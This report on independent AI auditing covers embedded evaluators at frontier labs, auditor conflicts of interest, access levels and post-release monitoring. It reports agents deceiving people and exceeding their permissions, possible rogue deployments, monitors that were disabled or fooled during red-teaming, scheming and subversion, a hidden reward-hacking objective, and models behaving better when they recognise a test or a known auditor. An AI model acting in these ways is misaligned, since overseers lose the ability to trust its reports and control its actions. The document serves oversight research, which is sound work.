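Earlier in the year, with less access, METR had less trouble publishing its evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents would escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from removals noted in the report, none of the four companies had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The comparison is rough because the subjects were different, but evaluators who see more secrets will probably have to leave more out, and the public may then learn less about how they reached their conclusions.

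### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman responded to Amodei's essay by promising outside researchers "employee level" access at OpenAI as well. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

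Each organisation has its own job:

- Apollo Research has placed six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.) The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
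- Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the assessors access to "some of the same internal resources" as its own researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

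Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that executives ignored a warning about poor monitoring, as reportedly happened to two employees before the Hugging Face break-in. If Apollo has no independent proof, such as an email, OpenAI can keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company control over the kind of evidence that outsiders would find hardest to get any other way.

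Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An evaluator has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which may be useful but isn't an independent check.

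### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

The blogger SE Gyges, the harshest critic of Amodei's proposal, answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) with a flat no. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but most of its objections apply to them.

Gyges' main complaint is about social ties. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed accountants' independence rules. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the government and have legal power.

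Working inside the company could make the problem worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators come to see things as the company does. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it difficult to criticise people who are almost their friends. Both spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

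The Gujarat experiment shows that better incentives can overcome a financial conflict, but it doesn't settle this, because those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory and had little time to make friends. Chiodo also believes that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. That need makes it hard to keep auditors at a distance. Apollo Research, which is now an embedded evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only finished models could not have caught problems like the ones behind the July break-in.

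METR's record is better evidence of its independence than any argument about its character. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claims about the risk of AI automating AI research, along with a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Earlier that year, according to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have told the public about them. But METR did this work before its staff moved in, and the friendships that Chiodo worries about take time to form.

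Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Six people can't watch everything Anthropic does, but auditors in any industry work from samples. However, those six are already about a sixth of METR's staff, and METR also has work to do at OpenAI. It would have to grow a great deal to put a team of this size in every frontier company. It may be able to fund that growth, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

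Some of METR's money has indirect links to Anthropic. Gyges traces $10 million of it to a programme at the research institute RAND. That programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects the grant was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. METR says it can't accept donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction, but this rule doesn't clearly cover money that started with investors and passed through two other organisations.

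Free use of the models seems a more direct conflict of interest. Gyges points out that access worth millions of dollars is a form of payment. METR would answer, correctly, that it can't test models without using them. But that also means donations can't make METR fully independent, because it would still need developers to give it access to frontier models.

METR has the weakest answer to the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges ranks this objection as the least important, but it looks at least as serious as the others. METR's staff know that the company can ask them to leave if they are too critical, just as Andersen's partners knew which clients mattered without Enron having to threaten them. Throwing METR out would embarrass Anthropic, especially now that it has advertised METR's presence, but Anthropic could also let the agreement lapse quietly or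 share a little less each year.

METR hasn't always wanted the role Amodei gave it. It once clarified that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything", or to be providing meaningful oversight. Some of the criticism therefore applies more to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than to METR's work.

### Remedies for conflicts of interest

Reformers have several ways to make auditors more independent, and each deals with a different conflict.

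| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | What it leaves | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers shopping for a lenient auditor | Friendships and careless work | Few qualified auditors, many with ties to developers |
| Pooled fees | Fear of losing income after a bad report | Free access, consulting work and job offers | Someone outside the industry must set and collect the fees |
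| Rotation | Familiarity that grows over the years | The next auditor's wish to keep its clients happy | New auditors need time to learn the systems |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job with the developer | Existing friendships and fees | Longer bans may put off scarce specialists |
| A body that audits auditors | False or careless reports going unnoticed | The developer's control over access | Its staff need the same expertise and secret evidence |

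Random assignment would end the competition for lenient verifiers that LawAI fears, but it needs a reasonable number of candidates. If five organisations could audit Anthropic and three were excluded for having close ties to it, only two would be left in the draw. Random assignment also wouldn't help much if all the candidates belonged to the same social circle.

Pooled fees should be easy to afford. At Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $1 million or more for a level 2 audit, one such audit a year for each of the accord's six signatories would cost at least $6 million in total. A levy on developers could raise that. In Gujarat the money came from research grants, so the experiment didn't test whether an industry would put up with paying into a pool for auditors it could not choose. The levy would also have to pay for computing power and access to models, or auditors would go on depending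 on developers' generosity. (Compulsory insurance approaches the conflict from the other side, by making the insurer pay for risks it misses.)

The evidence for rotation is weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because every new auditor also wanted to be hired again. Rotation makes more sense as a way to keep auditors from becoming too friendly with the company's staff. For example, METR could replace two of its six people at Anthropic every few months, so that the team always included both newcomers and people who knew the company. But more people would then see Anthropic's secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

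Cooling-off periods matter because evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of researchers. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to soften criticism of it now. California's ban on such moves ends with the audit, so an auditor can seek a job with the developer immediately afterward. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors also provide for cooling-off periods. A ban of several years would protect independence better, but some good researchers might refuse to become evaluators if they had to give up the best-paid jobs in their field for that long.

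An oversight body can catch an auditor who is still lenient after all this, but only if it checks the auditor's work. Gujarat's regulator had the power to remove dishonest auditors but rarely had reliable evidence against them until somebody re-checked their readings. For AI, such a body could re-check part of every audit rather than all of a few. It might choose a fifth of the findings in each report at random and have a second team redo the work from the original logs. California could do something like this with the auditors on its new register if it hired people who understood the work.

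All these remedies assume that the auditor has access to the developer, and only a legal duty would stop the developer from ending the arrangement. Amodei (2026) has since proposed such a duty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines federal legislation that includes both audits and embedded evaluators. Such a law could also send disputes about redactions to a regulator who has read the full report. Under the present terms, Anthropic decides what is too sensitive to publish, and Edwards expects such decisions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

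## What must an auditor see?

An independent auditor can still miss a serious problem if she sees too little of the company. Outside evaluators have usually worked with a finished or nearly finished model, and their time with it before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Some now argue that they need to see inside the model and to see how the company trains and uses it.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

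An auditor with black-box access sends a model inputs and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. She can find many defects this way, such as wrong doses in a model's answers to parents' questions about children's medicines.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a certain dangerous request. A black-box auditor who sends the request 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing only refusals. A grey-box auditor can see from the probabilities that the model might have answered. Missing this risk matters because a million such requests would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers.

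With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and can retrain a copy. Safety training sometimes teaches a model to refuse questions about weapons without removing the underlying knowledge. The model may then refuse every time, and its output probabilities may also point to refusal, yet a little retraining can get it to answer. An auditor who can retrain a copy can test what a thief could do with stolen weights.

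*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need white-box access to a model's internals because it helps them understand why the model behaves as it does. An auditor who knows only that a model passed 1,000 tests has to guess how it will handle the next one. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, code and the company's own test results. These might reveal that training rewarded a model for cheating, even if nobody has yet caught it cheating in use.

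### The hidden objective experiment

Researchers at Anthropic tested the value of deeper access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model a bad objective, which was to exploit invented flaws in the software that scores models' answers during training. One invented flaw was that the software preferred recipes containing chocolate, so the model put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

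Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not discover it.

This is good evidence that access helps, but only one team worked without it, and that team might have been unlucky or less skilled. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data. The data may have mattered more, because teams could search it for documents describing the made-up flaws. There might be no such documents for an objective that a model picked up by accident.

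### When a correct finding misleads

Even white-box access to a model leaves out most of the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They argue that risk comes from the way a company's software, computing hardware and management interact. In each of these invented examples, the auditor's finding is correct:

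| Finding | Wrong conclusion | What the auditor missed |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests in a chat window | The product is safe | The product can also browse the web and run code, and nobody tested it doing either |
| The company tests every model thoroughly before release | The company's AI is under control | Staff have used a stronger, untested model internally for three months |
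| The software guarding the weights is sound | Nobody can steal the weights | Technicians at a rented data centre can get at the servers |
| The monitors detect most misbehaviour | Staff would stop a misbehaving agent | Nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop a run |

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that testing an agent as if it were only a chatbot used to be common. Outside testers have more trouble avoiding the other mistakes, because they may not know that the internal model or the rented data centre exists.

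### Why testing the finished model comes too late

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing the final version of a model shortly before release misses some of the worst risks, because the developer may already have been using the model internally for a long time. During that time, a badly misaligned model could have started unauthorised copies of itself or tampered with the training of its successor. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had said in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

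Apollo also points out that the danger depends partly on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An auditor can't check those controls by testing the model alone.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators work inside companies and try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. The proposal concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They all refer to subversion, meaning an attempt by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors:

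1. **Training did not reward subversion.** An evaluator could refute this by finding high scores for runs in which a model had switched off a monitor.
2. **Strong tests and attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.** The evaluator could run harder tests, or show that the company's own were weak.
3. **The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it.** One clear case in the logs would refute this.
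4. **The company would notice subversive reasoning.** The evaluator could plant examples and see whether the monitors caught them.

The third claim is much easier to refute than to confirm. If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen runs and finds no attempt at subversion, she can be about 95% confident that it happens in fewer than one run in 1,000. A company with a million runs a month could still have hundreds of attempts in that time. The claim also depends on the fourth one, since finding no attempts is weak evidence if the evaluator couldn't have recognised them.

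METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* points out that training may suppress the evidence of misbehaviour without removing the cause. An evaluator would need the training records to investigate this, because the finished model would appear to behave well.

Testing claims gives auditors a definite task while the field still lacks agreed standards, and a company can't easily explain away a refuted claim. But the four claims cover only one kind of danger. A company could prove all of them and still have filters that fail to stop a novice from building a biological weapon. It is also debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would count as subversion, since the models got past their developer's controls but apparently only to find the answers to a test.

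Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than any outsider, but argues that spotting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside group can develop those skills by working with several developers. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does such work, and it is now examining these four areas at OpenAI. Apollo also says that the argument depends on most developers taking part.

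### What METR found inside four companies

METR had this kind of access for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also gave METR confidential information about how they used and monitored AI agents.

METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the answers:

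- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.
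- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool them.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as models improved.

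Two of the findings show what inside access adds. The companies shared details of their models' design, from which METR could tell that the best models were unable to carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A monitor that reads this writing therefore has a good chance of seeing a complicated plan, which METR could not have established from outputs alone. (This could change. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition may push developers towards designs that don't reason in readable text.)

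In a three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. Someone who knew only that the attack had succeeded would have thought the monitoring much worse than it was.

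METR acknowledges that any company could have dropped out of the exercise partway through without the public knowing. It also says that it wanted to keep good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't consider important. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from the report which one had the worst monitoring.

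### Models that recognise a test

Auditors also have reason to want deeper access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, can distort a test because some models behave better when they notice it, although a model could notice the test and still behave as usual.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. The researchers measured how often the model took covert actions, such as hiding something from its users. When they removed its reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such reasoning, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box auditor could not have run this experiment, because it required editing the model's reasoning as it worked.

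A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness.

An audit can understate how often a model cheats if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of ordinary tasks but only 5% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of an auditor's tests, she will measure a cheating rate of 17.5%, a little over half its rate on ordinary tasks. She can correct for this only if she knows both how often the model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour.

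Developers have published more about how often models treat a situation as a test than about how much this affects audit results. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or even of whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

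A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told that its behaviour is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

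Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that testers have to allow for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically about them. Apollo and AVERI go further and want evaluators to assume that such awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. This assumption seems too strong as a description of all models, given how little Fable 5.1 changed, but it may be a sensible precaution for an auditor who has no way to check.

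### Models that recognise the auditor

Models may also behave differently because of who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, including researchers at Transluce, published a study of what they call user awareness. They made up a list of 280 users in four equal groups:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
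- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans

They presented these identities to Claude through Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model the user's email address. For each identity, the model completed 100 items in each of four tasks. It predicted what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. The content of the tasks didn't depend on the user, so a model indifferent to the user's identity should have treated everyone alike.

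The average differences were small but very unlikely to be due to chance. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem, than with ordinary users. It also reasoned more often before responding, with an increase of 10 points on borderline requests.

Some individuals had a much larger effect. Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious with Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI.

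The researchers then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. With her name, 22 of them reported less confidence in their own conduct than they did with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often wrote in their reasoning that they recognised her, as Claude Opus 4.5 did 30% of the time. The newest Claude and GPT models almost never did, but their behaviour still changed, so an auditor who read only their reasoning would have missed the change.

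The study covers a narrow range of behaviour. Two of the four tasks measured what a model said about itself rather than what it did, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful. Askell was also not the best choice for every model. When the researchers tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, she ranked 45th, so the comparison across models may understate the effect in some model families.

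An auditor who logs in under her own name may see slightly different behaviour from what customers see. But an invented name can't reveal how a model treats a real person it recognises. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

A company has to protect everything an auditor sees, and the same auditor may work with several competing companies. Publishing only the auditor's conclusions protects company secrets, but readers then have to trust the auditor's judgement, as they did with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

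Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that each side therefore needs protection from the other.

OpenAI and many evaluators disagree about how much access is enough. OpenAI values outside testing as a protection against "self-confirmation" and has published principles and confidentiality terms for it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, its embedded assessors can see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff, but only as far as each evaluation requires.

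AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further. It calls for access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, including the ability to talk to staff one-on-one. It would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Many signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI and so would benefit from these terms, though others are independent academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton.

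OpenAI's approach exposes fewer secrets and should work well when the evaluator already knows what to look for. It works less well for problems the evaluator doesn't expect. An evaluator with the records of one training run might never ask about a hacking test in another department, which is where the problem occurred in July.

Giving auditors more access also gives attackers more people to target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. This danger is smaller when evaluators work on the developer's premises, because the secrets stay there.

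Outside testers can also lose control of the models. In July 2026 the security firm Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test environment had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet during hacking tests. The day before, the UK AI Security Institute had detected unusual data transfers in its own tests and contained the activity within about an hour. If more organisations run dangerous tests, each will need security as good as a developer's should be.

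Users' privacy is the hardest of these interests to reconcile with a good audit. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Sampling real conversations is the obvious way to do that, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. The open letter's proposal would let companies withhold customers' sensitive data even from embedded evaluators. Steinhardt doubts that random sampling is the right approach, because it doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

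Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. Without reading anyone's messages, an auditor could then learn, for example, how often a model had encouraged a delusion. She would first have to test the summarising system for mistakes, which she could do on conversations whose participants had agreed to let her read them.

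## How AI systems are monitored after release

Even an auditor with full access can only describe a system as it was when she examined it. After that, model updates, configuration drift and new uses can make her findings out of date. Suppose an auditor correctly finds in March that a chatbot answers ordinary questions safely. In April the developer lets the chatbot read users' email, and by June thousands of teenagers are asking it for advice about depression. Her finding now covers only a small part of what the chatbot does.

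Problems can also appear when nothing has changed. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that controlled tests can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may respond differently each time it gets the same input. Developers and their customers therefore have to keep monitoring systems after release.

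### The Epic Sepsis Model

One of the best-measured examples is hospital software far simpler than a frontier model. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hospitals could set it to alert staff when the estimate was high, and hundreds adopted it.

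Researchers usually measure a sepsis prediction model by the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

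Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected. Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three outside studies of the model and found a similar score of 0.65.

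The model also behaved differently when the patients changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts nurses had to deal with may have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker.

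Epic released a replacement for the model in 2022. The company says it began work on the new version in February 2021, before the Michigan validation appeared (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version uses an internationally agreed definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and got scores of 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own figures. But when they set it to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

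### Logs and automated classifiers

Monitoring starts with logs, because a company can't investigate events it didn't record. A useful log of a conversation includes what the user and the system wrote, and the model version, instructions, filters and tools in use at the time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that investigators need records of the company's decisions. Without them, a developer might see that dangerous answers became more common in May but not learn that somebody had loosened a filter on May 3.

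Records of what an AI system did may be split between several companies. If a bank uses an AI agent to handle customers' requests, the developer may have the agent's instructions and answers, while only the bank knows what happened to the accounts. Combining these records can be difficult because logs may contain personal data that neither company can legally share without consent.

Nobody can read every conversation, so developers screen them with classifiers. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of screening. Fast classifiers check a conversation as it happens and can block an answer. Slower ones, which use more computing power, then examine whatever the fast ones flagged. Other software periodically searches the logs for patterns that wouldn't be visible in any single conversation.

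Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations, one in a million of which is harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
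| Harmless | 99,999,900 | about 100,000 |

The company gets 99 true cases and about 100,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 1,000 is correct. At two minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 3,300 hours to check them all. If the 100 million conversations took place in a single day, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers for this one kind of harm.

Sepsis is much more common than that, but hospitals have the same problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined the newer version of Epic's sepsis model and found about 24 false alerts for every true one when it counted each prediction separately.

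A second classifier can remove many of the false alarms. If it keeps 99% of the true cases and clears 99% of the false ones, reviewers are left with about 98 true cases and 1,000 false ones. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both might well wrongly flag a novelist's question about poison.

The company would also find it hard to confirm that its classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations, since it would have to find the ones the classifier missed. It can plant examples and count how many the classifier catches, but real offenders may disguise their requests better than the company's testers do.

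### Human review of random samples

People can find problems that no classifier was looking for by reading conversations chosen at random. To find rare problems, however, they have to read a great many. Suppose a model fails in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance that a random conversation contains no failure is 0.9999, and the chance that *n* random conversations contain none is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. Reviewers who want a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure need that figure to fall to 5%:

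0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

Reviewing 30,000 conversations at three minutes each would take one person 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. If reviewers recognised the failure only half the time, they would need to review about 60,000. For a failure that happened once in a million conversations, they would need to review about 3 million, even if they always recognised it.

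Random samples are best for finding fairly common problems, such as wrong answers or flattery, while classifiers are better for rare dangers that the company can describe in advance. Both methods can miss a rare danger that nobody has thought of. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding one by reading more conversations where trouble seems likely, such as those involving a newly released feature, but they have to guess where to look.

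### Privacy and the analysis of usage

Monitoring may let strangers read people's private conversations with chatbots. In the example above, reviewers using a single classifier would read about 100,000 harmless conversations to find 99 harmful ones. Stored logs can also leak, and courts can demand them. Someone who knows this may decide not to ask a chatbot about an illness or a violent husband.

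Developers can argue that they learn a lot about usage without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic has built a tool called Clio for this. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts see the descriptions and each group's approximate size, so they might learn that many people had started asking for tax advice. Unlike a classifier, this method can find uses that nobody thought to look for.

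Clio is much less useful for finding rare harms. To protect privacy, it leaves out groups that are too small, so 100 harmful conversations among 100 million might never appear. Rao and colleagues note that Clio's developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. The developers also say that the tool can't establish for certain what a user intended. Removing names doesn't fully protect users, because research cited by Sidhu and colleagues shows that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data that a company has anonymised or combined.

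The reply is convincing for studying broad trends, but somebody should read the flagged conversation before a company bans a user or calls the police. The company can limit the intrusion by deleting old logs and recording each time an employee opens a conversation, so an auditor can check for abuse. More accurate classifiers also protect privacy. With the second classifier in the example, people would read about 1,000 harmless conversations instead of 100,000.

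### Repeated tests and user reports

Developers and outsiders can also send the live system the same questions every day or after every update, and compare its answers with those it gave at release. Suppose a model refused 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests in March. A drop to 97% in April could easily be chance, but a drop to 95% would mean that something has probably changed.

An outside auditor can do this through an ordinary customer account, which makes it one of the few kinds of monitoring that don't need the developer's cooperation. However, the developer's terms of service may forbid some of the questions. The auditor should replace some of the questions regularly, in case the developer recognises them in its logs. Evaluation awareness can also distort these tests.

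Tests work best when the tester knows the right answer, but Rao and colleagues report that companies monitoring live systems often lack reliable answers to compare outputs against, or get them late. A hospital may not learn for days whether an alert was right, and an adviser whose chatbot recommends a pension may not learn for decades whether the recommendation was good.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody designed a test for. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered operational failures in general, so the share for safety problems may differ. At Michigan, nurses' complaints led the hospital to pause its sepsis alerts more than a year before the validation study appeared.

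A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system is safe, because users report selectively. A participant in a NIST workshop warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Some users don't know where to complain. A user who made a bad decision because a chatbot flattered them may not think anything went wrong, and someone who gets past the filters to commit a crime won't report that the filters failed.

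### Monitoring agents

Companies have to monitor an AI agent's actions as well as its words. An agent might open a customer file, compress it and send it to an outside address. Each step could be part of its job, but together they could be theft. The monitor therefore has to examine the whole sequence and compare it with what the user asked for and what the agent had permission to do.

A monitor can check an AI agent's action before it happens or review it afterwards. Checking every action first would slow the agent down, but reviewing a payment after the money has gone may be too late. A sensible compromise is to check actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, before they happen and review the rest later. People can't approve thousands of actions an hour, so other AI models do much of the checking, and they also make mistakes.

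Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning can catch some plans early. But Rao and colleagues cite a warning that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" to keep that reasoning useful, such as using a slightly less capable model because its reasoning is easier to follow.

Agents also act on systems that belong to other people. If agents carried identifiers, a website's operator could tell which one had caused a problem and whom to contact. No standard for such identifiers is in general use yet. Identifiers also create another privacy risk, because the times and details of an agent's actions may be enough to identify its user.

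### Audit findings that lapse

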